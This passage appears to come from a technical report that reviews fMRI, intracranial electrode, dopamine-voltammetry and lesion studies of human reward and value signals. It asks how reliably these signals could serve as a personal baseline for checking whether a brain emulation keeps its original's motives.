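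The ICC comes from only four people and would have been higher if they had happened to differ more from one another. The split-half figures also seem to come from reward trials alone, while the retest figures come from the difference between reward trials and comparison trials, which is usually noisier. And a signal can hold steady through a run for reasons unrelated to the person's mind, such as caffeine's effect on blood flow or the position of the head in the scanner, which differs slightly each time.

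#### Mood and alertness

If the changes between sessions are real, something about the person should predict them. Mattoni and colleagues tested mood at the time, positive feelings over the previous few days, and alertness as predictors. In the monetary incentive delay task, these explained an average of 10% of each person's variation in the ventral striatum and 20% in the reward signature. The highest figure was 31%, for one woman's reward signature.

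Chance alone could produce percentages like these, because each person contributed at most 24 runs per task. In an ordinary regression with 24 observations, three predictors unrelated to the signal would explain about 13% of the variance on average (3 divided by 23). The 10% for the ventral striatum is therefore no better than chance. The 31% is the largest of 16 such results, and with that woman's 22 runs it would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. She was also taking a stimulant medication and moved her head more than the other three.

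The figures have also changed. For the signature, the 2025 paper gives 15%, 31%, 15% and 19% for the four volunteers. A 2026 conference poster by Mattoni and colleagues, which has the same title, gives 15%, 37%, 15% and 32% and describes the paper as in press. Both versions suggest that mood and alertness matter somewhat, but neither reliably estimates how much.

The happy memories and music provide a more direct test, because the researchers used them to change people's mood. Mood rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The response to a possible win then rose slightly in all four people when measured with the signature, and in three of the four when measured in the ventral striatum, but the change was not statistically significant across the group.

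Mattoni and colleagues also cite a larger study with a similar result. Flournoy and colleagues scanned 30 people monthly for a year during an emotion task. ICCs were close to zero across the brain, but the task activated consistent areas in each person, and mood, sleep and stress helped explain the changes between sessions. The study did not measure reward, but it makes it more likely that the Night Owls results reflect real changes in people and not just something peculiar to the four Night Owls volunteers.

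### Measures that do better

The reward signature was usually more stable than activity in the ventral striatum, perhaps because combining many voxels cancels some of the noise in each. Its retest ICC still reached only about 0.35 in the card game, which is poor by the usual standard.

Another approach is to fit a model of the person's expectations directly to the brain signal. Howlett, Harlé and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian deconvolution for computational cognitive modeling of fMRI data*, did this with 51 people who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and did the monetary incentive delay task twice, about ten weeks apart. In their model, the error is again R − V, but R is now the amount of money that a cue puts at stake and V is the amount the person expected it to. The expectation also changes by a different rule:

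new V = ⅓ × V + ⅓ × R + ⅓ × prior

The person's expectation keeps drifting back to the prior. If the prior and V are both $2 and a $5 cue appears, the error is $3 and the new V is (2 + 5 + 2)/3, or $3. A second $5 cue then produces an error of only $2. The model has one more personal quantity, β, for how strongly the striatum responds to each unit of error.

β had an ICC of 0.47 and the prior had an ICC of 0.26, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary difference between cues with and without money to win. But about two-thirds of the volunteers received a psychological treatment between the scans, which was intended to increase positive emotion and might have changed their response to reward. Among the 18 who were only on a waiting list, the ICCs were 0.31 for β, 0.36 for the prior and 0.29 for the ordinary measure, so the advantage of the model almost disappeared. Howlett and colleagues caution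 that this subgroup was too small to give reliable figures.

They also found that the striatum responded less to a cue when the previous cue had offered more money. Researchers comparing an emulation with its original would therefore need to show both the same cues in the same order.

*Reliability in adolescent fMRI within two years* (Vetter, Steding and colleagues, 2017) reports scans of 104 adolescents at age 14 and again at 16. In one task, the volunteers chose between a fixed amount of money now and a larger amount later. The whole-brain ICC was 0.74.

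However, Vetter and colleagues calculated this ICC across the voxels of each person's brain, so a high value means the areas most active at 14 were still the most active at 16. It does not measure differences between people. Everyone's visual cortex becomes active when they look at a screen, so a stranger's scan might have matched almost as well. The analysis also compared making a decision with resting, not high value with low value. The ICCs were only 0.32 to 0.52 in the ventral striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobe.

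The volunteers' behaviour also changed. Their willingness to wait for money, estimated from their choices, had an ICC of 0.47 over the two years. Because their preferences were changing, perfectly stable brain signals would have been surprising. The same would apply to an adult if several years passed between the recordings and the scan.

There is less retest evidence on the vmPFC, even though group studies link it to value more clearly than they link the striatum. The retest studies described here concentrate on the striatum and on winning or losing money. None of them reports how stable a person's vmPFC signal is across scans when they choose between goods of different value, which is probably the most important measurement for checking motives.

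### How many sessions it would take

Averaging several sessions makes an unstable signal more reliable, because the ups and downs partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k sessions:

reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Reaching an ICC of 0.80 takes 36 sessions if the ICC of a single session is 0.10, and eight if it is 0.35. At the Night Owls' pace of two sessions a week, that would take about 18 weeks or four weeks, respectively.

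The formula assumes that the fluctuations in different sessions are independent. If a man is depressed for two months, his depression will affect all 16 sessions held during that time, and averaging them will not remove the effect. Sessions spread over a year would better show what is normal for him, although he might get bored with the task.

The emulation would also need to be tested in a variety of moods. Researchers could restart it repeatedly from the same saved state, but every run would begin in the same mood. The average of those runs would show how the emulation responds in that mood, so comparing it with the man's average over a year could make a good emulation look inaccurate.

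### Comparing people and emulations in the same state

A low ICC shows that a measure is bad at telling people apart, but not that it is inaccurate or that its changes are random. For example, a doctor can use an excellent thermometer to detect a fever, even though its readings of healthy people would have a low ICC. Most people have similar average temperatures, and everyone's temperature rises and falls during the day.

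A reward signal that changes with mood could be useful in a similar way. Suppose that a person's signal follows a simple rule:

signal = a + b × mood + noise

Here a is the person's signal at neutral mood, and b is how much it rises for each point of improvement in mood. Suppose Maria's signal is 1 when she is sad, 2 when her mood is neutral and 3 when she is happy, while Tom's is always 2. If both are sad as often as they are happy, their signals both average 2, so averaging more sessions will not distinguish them. But only Maria's emulation should produce a stronger signal when it is happy.

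Researchers could test this by giving the emulation the same happy memory and music they gave Maria, then checking whether its response to a possible reward rose as much as hers did. The emulation would need to have moods, which depend on sleep, hormones and slow chemical signalling as well as on wiring. The test would also require b to be a lasting characteristic of the person, which nobody has established for reward signals. In the Night Owls data, alertness was the best predictor of the signature for one volunteer and recent positive feelings for another, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

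If the emulation's signal differed from Maria's, its builders could always excuse the difference by claiming that the emulation had been in a different mood. To prevent this, they would have to estimate a and b from Maria's recordings, decide how to measure the emulation's mood, and commit to a range of acceptable results before they ran the test.

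## Electrode recordings of value in patients

Intracranial electrodes record electrical activity, while functional MRI measures blood flow, so electrodes might provide a steadier baseline for comparison with an emulation. But few people have them, and doctors place them for treatment, not to find out what the person wants.

### Who has electrodes in their brain

Most patients with electrodes implanted for these recordings have epilepsy that drugs do not control. The electrodes can stay in for up to two weeks before surgery, and some patients agree to take part in experiments during that time.

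Some electrodes are thin rods that reach deep into the brain, with metal contacts along their length. Others are strips or grids that lie on its surface. Lopez-Persem, Bastin and colleagues (2020) collected data from 4,273 contacts in 36 patients for *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system*. Their study had the most patients of the 15 studies of reward that Tong (2026) reviewed in *Emerging insights in human brain and behavior from intracranial recordings*. The average was about 12. Even so, the 2020 study did not cover the ventral striatum or the posterior cingulate, two of the regions that imaging studies link most closely to value.

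Other patients have electrodes for deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses into a chosen structure. Surgeons sometimes choose the nucleus accumbens, which *Neural Circuit and Clinical Insights from Intraoperative Recordings* describes as a primary target for treating addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### High-frequency activity

The voltage at a contact contains slow waves and much faster fluctuations. Researchers studying value usually keep only the fluctuations between about 50 and 150 cycles per second, though the limits vary. They then calculate the power of these fluctuations, which measures how large they are. This high-frequency activity tends to rise when nearby neurons fire more and to follow the BOLD signal. Researchers can test whether the power follows value at each moment after an item appears on the screen, much as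 they do with the signal in a voxel.

High-frequency activity reflects more than how often neurons fire. *Encoding of Multiple Reward-Related Computations in Transient and Sustained High-Frequency Activity* (Saez, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a trace of local activity at synapses, and estimates that a contact on the brain's surface picks up hundreds of thousands of neurons. In monkeys, *Spatiotemporal dynamics of information encoding revealed in orbitofrontal high-gamma* reports that this activity followed expected reward more often in the front of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) than in the back, a difference that single neurons in the same area barely showed. An emulation's high-frequency activity could therefore be wrong even if a sample of its neurons fired at the right rates.

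### Ratings of food, faces and paintings

All 36 patients in Lopez-Persem and colleagues' study rated how much they liked various foods, then chose between pairs of them. Fourteen patients did a longer version that included faces and paintings. These patients first estimated each face's age and each painting's date, and later rated how much they liked each one. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

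High-frequency activity rose with the food's rating in 18 of the 77 brain regions that had enough contacts to analyse. Lopez-Persem and colleagues focused on four of these: the vmPFC, the lateral OFC, the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex. After the food appeared, the signal became significant at 0.16 seconds in the hippocampus, 0.36 seconds in the lateral OFC and 0.77 seconds in the vmPFC. Functional MRI is too slow to show this order. It has also mostly failed to find value signals in the lateral OFC, perhaps partly because air in the sinuses distorts the scanner's signal there.

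The researchers then tested for four properties that earlier imaging studies had reported.

In both the frontal and the hippocampal regions, the signal tracked how much patients liked faces and paintings as well as food. This fits the common-currency hypothesis, although an electrode contact, like a voxel, could be mixing signals from separate groups of neurons.

The signal was also automatic, meaning that it appeared even when nobody had asked the patients what they liked. While they were guessing ages and dates, activity in the frontal regions still followed the ratings they would give later. However, the signal was reversed between 0.5 and 0.75 seconds, with lower activity for items they liked, before activity for those items became higher over the next quarter of a second. In the hippocampal regions, only the reversed signal appeared. An emulation would need exactly the same instructions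 as its original, because the same painting can produce opposite signals depending on the question asked.

Higher activity in the frontal regions during the 0.2 seconds before a food appeared also predicted a higher rating of that food. If this is right, part of a person's rating reflects the state their brain happened to be in, and a faithful emulation could rate the same food differently on different trials.

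The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the others. The main test treated 225 contacts, each measured in two frequency bands, as 450 separate observations, but two bands from the same contact are unlikely to be independent. If they carried identical information, the test statistic would fall from 2.38 to about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The effect was also absent among the 14 patients who did the longer version. However, a separate analysis of all the patients did detect it, using a program trained to tell high ratings from low ones.

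Finally, activity depended on the square of the rating as well as the rating itself, so strong dislike could raise it too. Lopez-Persem and colleagues interpret the squared part as confidence, because people were surest of their answers near the ends of the scale. They argue that it is not salience, because it also appeared for estimates of age. It can be written like this:

signal = b × rating + c × rating²

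Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5. A man who dislikes olives and rates them −2 would produce a signal of 1 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2)², or 0. If his emulation is indifferent to olives and rates them 0, its signal would also be 0. Because the signals can match when the ratings differ, researchers would have to test many items, from hated to loved, and compare b and c separately.

### Gambles, gains and losses

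Activity at a single contact can also vary with several quantities related to reward. Saez and colleagues recorded from 192 sites in the OFC while ten patients chose between a sure prize and a gamble with known odds, in a session that lasted only 15 to 20 minutes. During the choice, high-frequency activity varied with the chance of winning, the risk and the expected value of the chosen option. Afterwards it varied with wins, losses, prediction errors and regret, defined as the extra money the other option would have paid.

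On average, each quantity appeared at about 21% of the sites. The test was fairly lenient, because a site counted if it passed the usual threshold at five consecutive time points anywhere in the trial. But the researchers did not see similar patterns when they tested for activity related to pressing the left or right button, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the result.

The number of patients with each signal matters more for a personal baseline. Saez and colleagues found each signal in at least six of the ten patients, and in about seven on average. The others may have lacked the signal, or their electrodes may have been in the wrong place. If someone's recordings showed no response to regret, researchers couldn't tell whether that person's emulation should have one.

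Measuring responses to gains and losses may require electrodes in different places. In 2021, Gueguen and colleagues recorded from 20 patients who were learning which symbols tended to win a euro and which tended to avoid losing one. The electrodes covered the vmPFC, the lateral OFC, the anterior insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper side of the frontal lobe). According to Tong, high-frequency activity signalled rewards and punishments in anatomically distinct regions. Researchers who recorded only from a region that responds to rewards could therefore fail to notice that an emulation had stopped caring about losses.

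### The effect of the previous trial

In Howlett and colleagues' scans, the striatum's response to a cue depended on the cue before it. Electrode recordings show a similar effect, called context dependence, which could make a perfect emulation look faulty.

The clearest human evidence comes from 20 epilepsy patients in Taipei, who bid for snacks in the kind of auction described earlier. They saw 100 snacks twice each in random order. High-frequency activity in the OFC rose with the value of the current snack and fell with the value of the previous one. The effect of the previous snack remained after several checks, including one for activity that carried over from trial to trial.

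About 29% of the 166 OFC contacts showed a significant effect. Of these, 52% followed only the current value, 31% only the previous value, and 17% both, so the two signals came mostly from different sites. The previous value also seemed to account for more of the overall variation in OFC activity than the current value did.

A simple version of the relationship is:

signal = b₁ × current value − b₂ × previous value

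Suppose Ana values a biscuit at $3, and that b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.5. If she sees the biscuit after an apple she values at $1, her signal is 3 − 0.5, or 2.5. If her emulation sees it after a cake worth $4, the signal is 3 − 2, or 1. The emulation would seem to have lost more than half of Ana's interest in biscuits, although it values them exactly as she does. (The brain might divide by the previous value instead of subtracting it. The Taipei analysis could not tell these apart, but the problem is the same.)

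Keeping the items in the same order for both would solve this, which is easy when people only rate or bid for things. It is harder in a gambling task, because if the emulation makes a different choice, it may get a different outcome, and its history no longer matches the original's. The effect seems to be brief, though. The Taipei recordings showed no significant effect of the snack two trials back, although the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Saez and colleagues also found traces of the previous gamble in the OFC but none of earlier gambles. If that holds generally, researchers could discard the first trial and would not need to reproduce everything Ana did that morning.

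After a high bid, patients tended to bid more for the next snack, even though a high value on one trial lowered OFC activity on the next. If this activity directly set the price people were willing to pay, their bids should have fallen. Bids therefore don't simply follow from the OFC signal, so both would need checking in an emulation.

### The nucleus accumbens and single neurons

Imaging studies find prediction errors most consistently in the ventral striatum, so electrodes there should detect them too. *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials* (Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015) tested this in epilepsy patients who had received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for deep brain stimulation. The wires remained accessible for six days after surgery, and the researchers recorded between the third and fifth days. They analysed five patients, who each chose 200 times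 whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing money.

In all five patients, the voltage after a win differed from the voltage after a loss. A prediction error signal should also depend on the size of the win and on the gamble's expected value. But the voltage did not reliably differ between a win of 25 cents and a win of a euro, and it rarely depended on the expected value. Only one patient had a signal that met both requirements, and that patient's choices bore no relation to the value of the gambles.

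This is hard to reconcile with the scanner results. Stenner and colleagues suggest that functional MRI may blend responses to expectation and to outcome that occur at different times. They also note that in 2012 Patel and colleagues recorded individual accumbens neurons whose firing was consistent with prediction errors. The local field potential mostly reflects neurons' input, so the error might emerge only in their output. Researchers would have to compare the same kind of signal in the emulation and the original, because a faithful emulation might produce prediction errors in its spikes but not in its field potential.

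Three of the patients had signals that followed the value of the gamble before the outcome, but each had a different one. In one patient, power between 40 and 90 cycles per second fell in the right accumbens soon after the options appeared. In another, power above 185 cycles per second rose on the left before the choice. In the third, a slower voltage signal on the left changed just after the choice. These differences would be very useful if they were lasting features of each person, but they could also be chance, because the researchers ran several tests on each patient and did not repeat the experiment on another day.

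Tong also describes a 2023 study in which Aquino and colleagues recorded 436 individual neurons in 20 patients choosing between slot machines. The neurons were in the vmPFC, the anterior cingulate and the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps to prepare actions. Neurons in this last region combined features of each option into one value signal. An emulation would contain a counterpart of every neuron in the scan, so in principle researchers could compare a recorded neuron with its copy. They would first have to identify which of the many neurons near the wire they had recorded.

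### Electrodes as a personal baseline

None of the electrode studies described here reports an ICC, or any other measure of whether a person's value signal was the same on another day. Tong calls long-term clinical data of this kind sparse. If the reward response does change with mood, it will still vary when recorded with better instruments.

Some of the data needed for a first estimate may already exist. Patients in Gueguen and colleagues' study did three to six sessions of 96 trials each, and Aquino and colleagues split their task into two sessions. Reliability between these sessions is worth calculating, though the sessions probably took place during a single hospital stay.

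Permanent implants could record value signals for months. In *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022) tested a device that monitors brain activity and stimulates in response to it. If a patient did the same reward task every week, the recordings could show which parts of the signal last. Researchers would have to account for the stimulation, which could change what the person wants.

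A more basic problem is that the electrodes sample few of the relevant sites in any one patient. The Taipei patients had about eight OFC contacts each, and on average fewer than two of these carried a significant signal of current value. Lopez-Persem and colleagues seldom had electrodes in all their regions of interest in the same person. Sites that carry the signal are also mixed with sites that do not, so a virtual electrode misplaced by a few millimetres in the emulation could miss the signal.

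A personal baseline comes from one patient with one illness and one set of drugs, so their effects can't average out as they might across a group. Lopez-Persem and colleagues argue that their patients had different forms of epilepsy, which are unlikely to have distorted everyone's signals in the same way. Stenner and colleagues make a similar argument about anticonvulsant drugs. Both arguments are reasonable for group averages, but they don't cover a single patient's baseline. A faithful emulation should reproduce the patient's epilepsy. Many anticonvulsants block ion channels that neurons need to fire, and the emulation would reproduce the drugs' effects only if its builders simulated them.

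Surgery may change the brain. Two of Stenner and colleagues' patients had already had part of a temporal lobe removed. If surgeons removed tissue after the baseline recordings, an emulation built from a later scan would lack that tissue, and its signals might differ from the recordings because it accurately reproduced the changed brain.

Healthy people would need brain surgery with no medical benefit to get these recordings. *Cortical drive of low-frequency oscillations in the human nucleus accumbens* notes that recordings from the nucleus accumbens are available only when there is a clinical reason for deep brain stimulation. Most people who wanted to be emulated would therefore have to rely on functional MRI for their own baseline. Patients with electrodes could still help them by showing how well value signals measured with functional MRI agree with the underlying electrical activity.

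## Dopamine measurements in the human brain

Functional MRI and electrical recordings cannot measure how much dopamine reaches the neurons in a region. Positron emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer, and microdialysis, which samples brain fluid through a fine probe, can measure such chemicals. But *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* (Bang, Kishida and colleagues, 2020) notes that both take minutes, while dopamine can change in a fraction of a second. Voltammetry is fast enough to follow these changes. *Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum* (Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a recording from one patient's caudate during brain surgery, which showed that voltammetry could work in a person.

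### How voltammetry estimates dopamine

The sensor is a carbon fibre whose exposed tip is about 0.12 millimetres long. Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016), in *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, describe how it works in patients. Ten times a second, the equipment raises the voltage on the fibre from −0.6 to +1.4 volts and lowers it again, each time within 10 milliseconds. Dopamine touching the fibre loses electrons as the voltage rises and regains them as it falls, which changes the current. *Cocaine Seeking And Taking Are Oppositely Regulated By Dopamine* reports that in rats these reactions occur at about +0.7 and −0.3 volts respectively.

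Other chemicals and changes in acidity also affect the current, so no single point on the curve gives the amount of dopamine. The researchers instead use the whole curve. They take 999 numbers, each showing how fast the current is changing at one moment in the sweep, and combine them in a weighted sum:

estimated dopamine = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉₉₉x₉₉₉

The x values come from the patient. To find the weights, β, researchers put similar electrodes in salt solution in the laboratory, add known amounts of dopamine, and use a program to calculate the weights that best predict those amounts. The program penalises large or numerous weights to avoid fitting noise.

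This training introduces error because it uses different electrodes from the one in the brain. Lohrenz and colleagues found that weights trained on one electrode can be seriously wrong for another. Even the electrode used in surgery changes during the recording. Lohrenz and colleagues reduce the problem by training on several electrodes whose current curves resemble those of the patient's electrode, and the estimates then do well on laboratory solutions. But brain tissue differs from salt water, and nobody knows the true concentration around the fibre in a patient. In rats, researchers can at least trigger dopamine release electrically at the same spot and compare the signals, as *Nucleus Accumbens Shell Dopamine Preferentially Tracks Information Related to Outcome Value* describes.

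Researchers also rescale the estimates. Lohrenz and colleagues took the estimates from the six seconds around each outcome, subtracted their average and divided by their standard deviation. This makes different electrodes easier to compare, but it hides the size of the changes. If an emulation's dopamine rose and fell half as much as the person's, the rescaled traces would be identical.

### A mixture of actual and missed outcomes

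Some of the earliest human evidence came from recordings of neurons rather than measurements of dopamine itself. *A computational approach to “free will” constrained by the games we play* describes a 2009 study in which Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure with many dopamine neurons, while patients with Parkinson's disease played a gambling game during surgery. Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023) regard this as clear evidence that probable dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*. Trutti's scans showed no such signal in the midbrain.

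Dopamine release turned out to be more complicated. Kishida, Saez and colleagues measured it in 17 patients with Parkinson's disease who were playing an investment game (*Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, 2016). On each of about 120 turns, the patients chose what fraction of their money to bet on a market, then saw the price rise or fall.

If dopamine followed the reward prediction error, it should have been higher after better-than-expected results than after worse-than-expected ones. Across all the trials, there was no clear difference. Dopamine was higher after the better results when patients had bet nearly everything, as the theory predicts, but lower when they had bet half or less.

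Kishida and colleagues concluded that dopamine combines the prediction error with a counterfactual error, which depends on how much better or worse things could have been. Montague, Kishida and colleagues (2016), in *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, give a formula for it. If the price changes by a fraction r and the person has bet a fraction b, they earn b × r, but would have earned r by betting everything:

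counterfactual error = r − b × r = r × (1 − b)

They propose that dopamine follows the prediction error minus this amount. Suppose someone has $100 and expects the price to stay the same, and suppose both parts count equally. The signal is then:

| Bet | Price rises 10% | Price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 − 0 = +10 | −10 − 0 = −10 |
| $50 | 5 − 5 = 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| $20 | 2 − 8 = −6 | −2 + 8 = +6 |

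The person who bet $20 makes a profit when the price rises, but the signal drops because a larger bet would have earned more. In the recordings, the changeover came at somewhat higher bets, between 60% and 80%.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than one would expect from the number of patients. Of about 2,000 outcomes, the small-bet comparison used 440 and the large-bet comparison used 218, according to Lohrenz and colleagues. Both excluded large prediction errors, and the small-bet comparison also excluded outcomes where the prediction error and the price change had opposite signs. Bang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, later summarised it as showing that dopamine encodes reward prediction errors, although the 2016 paper had concluded that dopamine does not.

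If the reversal is real, anyone who used a plain prediction error as the expected signal could reject a good emulation. Suppose a cautious woman usually bets 20%. Her dopamine falls when the market rises, and so does her emulation's. A program that tested for R − V would flag both as faulty. It would be safer to compare the emulation with the woman's own recordings, for bets of the same size.

Montague and colleagues suggest three possible origins for the mixture. Ordinary dopamine neurons might compute both parts, or a separate group of dopamine neurons might supply the counterfactual part. Serotonin neurons could also supply it, because they can take up dopamine and release it. They cite evidence that serotonin neurons do this during treatment with levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, so the mixture might partly be an effect of treatment. If serotonin neurons do supply the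 counterfactual part, an emulation whose serotonin neurons released only serotonin would lack it, even with perfect wiring.

### Punishment, fairness and tasks without rewards

Sands and colleagues recorded from the caudate of three patients who had essential tremor rather than Parkinson's disease. Researchers think essential tremor, a movement disorder, leaves the dopamine system largely intact. The patients made 150 choices. In some, they could win $1 or nothing, and in others, they could lose $1 or nothing. The amounts changed later in the task.

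When Sands and colleagues sorted events by an ordinary prediction error, dopamine was higher for positive errors than for negative ones after 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, but only on trials with possible gains. They then tried a model in which people learn about rewards and punishments separately. When they sorted the same 474 events from the loss trials by this model's punishment errors, dopamine was lower 0.4 to 0.6 seconds after the event if the punishment was worse than expected. This model also predicted choices better than the ordinary one, in the patients and in 42 healthy adults.

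An ordinary prediction error would also be lower after an unexpectedly bad punishment. The case for two systems therefore depends on the timing and on which events are worse than expected under each model. Several of the differences barely reached significance in one-tailed tests. Researchers comparing an emulation with its original should keep the unsorted recordings, since a difference can appear under one model and disappear under another.

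Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, measured dopamine and serotonin in four patients with Parkinson's disease as they played the ultimatum game. Someone proposes how to divide $20, and if the patient rejects the split, neither side gets anything. Dopamine followed the difference between the current offer and the previous one, while serotonin followed the current offer. An offer of $5 would therefore tend to raise dopamine after an offer of $2 and lower it after an offer of $8. The previous snack had a similar effect in the Taipei recordings, so the emulation would again have to receive the offers in the same order as the person.

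Overall dopamine levels were also higher when patients believed that a person was making the offers. A program made all the offers, but patients accepted 50% of those they thought came from a person and 75% of those they thought came from a computer. An emulation that knew it was running on a computer might doubt that the other players were human, and its dopamine might be lower for that reason alone. The patients also knew that they would not receive the money, so their responses may be a poor measure of how much they wanted it.

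The preprint *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals* (Davis, Perl and colleagues, September 2026) supports the social effect with recordings from single neurons during a repeated version of the game. Probable dopamine neurons tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the player had come to expect, and did so more strongly when the other player appeared to be human.

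Dopamine can change even when a task offers no reward. Bang and colleagues asked five patients to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. In one patient, dopamine varied with how unusual the order of the trials was. In another, dopamine changed steadily as each choice approached. This second patient's electrode was in the putamen, a part of the striatum more closely linked to movement. The two results could differ because of lasting differences between the people or because of where the electrodes were, and one session per patient is not enough to tell which.

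### Rival accounts from animal research

*Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* reports that the prediction error was a good first approximation of dopamine activity in three parts of the mouse striatum, although turning movements also activated one of them.

But dopamine neurons may not all signal the same error. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues proposed that some learn more from good surprises and others more from bad ones, so that together they encode the range of likely rewards, not just the average. Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Voltammetry measures the combined dopamine at one spot, so it could miss a change in how the neurons differ, even one that made an emulation less patient than the original person.

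Some dopamine signals concern actions. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that signals in the outer striatum most closely resembled errors in predicting an action's value. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) described a dopamine signal in mice that tracked how unexpected an action was, regardless of its value. Such a signal could strengthen habits directly, which fits Hayden and Niv's argument that the brain can learn what to do without computing value.

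In *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, Schultz (2019) reviewed the animal evidence and concluded that no simple account seems to explain all the various dopamine signals. He also concluded that dopamine neurons do not seem to encode errors about punishment, which is hard to reconcile with how Sands and colleagues interpreted the results from their three patients.

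### Dopamine and the BOLD signal

If the BOLD signal in the striatum closely followed dopamine, a scan could replace surgery for measuring it. The two are certainly connected. Lohrenz and colleagues cite an experiment by Ferenczi and colleagues in which activating dopamine neurons in rats with light produced a BOLD response in the striatum. In people, drugs that act on dopamine change the size of the BOLD response to prediction errors, as Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues found in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*.

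But Ferenczi and colleagues also found that stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex weakened the striatum's BOLD response to activity in the same dopamine neurons. The same dopamine activity can therefore produce different BOLD signals, depending on cortical activity.

In people, the two signals sometimes come apart completely. Lohrenz and colleagues compared the 17 patients from the investment game with 54 volunteers who had played almost the same game in a scanner. The table shows how each signal after a better-than-expected result compared with the signal after a worse one, leaving out large prediction errors:

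| Share of money bet | BOLD signal | Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | Higher | Lower |
| 60–80% | Higher | No clear difference |
| 90–100% | No clear difference | Higher |

With large errors included, both signals were higher after better results when people bet at least 90%.

The two signals came from different people, which weakens the comparison. The patients were older and had Parkinson's disease, although their betting did not differ significantly from the volunteers'. The BOLD signal also blends several seconds of activity, whereas the dopamine differences appeared within half a second. But neither age nor disease readily explains why the dopamine pattern reverses with the size of the bet. Until someone measures both signals in the same people, researchers should not assume that an emulation with the right BOLD response also has the right dopamine signal.

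### Dopamine as a personal baseline

The existing recordings are too brief and noisy to characterise one person. In Sands and colleagues' data, the clearest difference between positive and negative reward errors had a t-statistic of 2.57 with all three patients' trials combined. If each patient contributed equally, the expected value for one patient would be about 2.57/√3, or 1.5, which is not significant even in a one-tailed test. Researchers would need to detect the signal reliably in one patient before using it to judge that patient's emulation.

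Recording time during surgery is hard to extend. In both the investment and ultimatum studies, the research could add at most 30 minutes to the operation, and in the investment study the electrode needed 10 minutes to settle before the game began. The surgical route also determines where the electrode goes. These studies recorded from the caudate, putamen and substantia nigra, not from the ventral striatum, where imaging studies find value signals most consistently.

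Many of the patients had Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons. Batten and colleagues argue that their findings probably extend to healthy people, partly because an earlier study found comparable responses in patients with essential tremor. As with the epilepsy patients, these measurements support general findings more than they establish any one person's baseline.

Medication also complicates the comparison. Batten and colleagues' patients stopped taking their Parkinson's drugs for the surgery, so the recordings show their dopamine in an unmedicated state. The drugs might alter what the patients want in everyday life, so their emulations would have to be tested in both the medicated and unmedicated states.

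Batten and colleagues recorded four patients twice, during operations 14 to 28 days apart, as they played the ultimatum game. However, the second operation was on the other side of the brain, the human players had new names and faces, and the human and computer rounds came in the opposite order. They rescaled each session separately and treated the eight sessions as separate datasets, so their analysis does not show how well a patient's two recordings agreed. With only four patients, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) would be very imprecise, but even a rough comparison of each patient's two sessions would be useful.

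Epilepsy patients may offer a better opportunity. Batten and colleagues note that researchers have recently adapted the method to the depth electrodes that doctors use to monitor epilepsy. A patient without Parkinson's disease could then perhaps repeat a task on several days, with the electrode in the same spot and without the pressure of an operation.

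## Lesion, drug and stimulation studies

Brain scans and electrode recordings show which signals accompany wanting, but not whether those signals help cause it. A speedometer needle closely tracks a car's speed, but moving the needle by hand does not speed up the car. If value signals are like the needle, an emulation could match all of them and still have different motives.

To find out, researchers have to change the brain and see whether the motives change too. They can study people with brain damage, give volunteers drugs, or stimulate the brain with an electric current.

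### Preferences after damage to the vmPFC

If people need the vmPFC to compare values, damage to it should disrupt even a choice between two fruits. Fellows and Farah tested this in 2007 with choices between foods, colours and famous people. Patients with vmPFC damage more often made inconsistent choices, such as apple over pear, pear over plum, and then plum over apple.

In *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012) repeated the test with 15 patients who had damage to the vmPFC or the neighbouring part of the OFC, comparing them with eight patients who had other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Each person made 330 choices between pairs of fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes or puppies. The researchers ranked the items by how often that person chose them, and counted an error whenever the person picked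 the lower-ranked item of a pair.

The vmPFC patients averaged about 29 errors each. They were also slightly, but not significantly, worse than the others at perceptual judgments, such as which of two lines was longer. Per category, they made three more errors on preferences than on perception, compared with 1.5 for the other patients and 1.1 for the healthy people. So the damage seems to affect preferences in particular, not just concentration.

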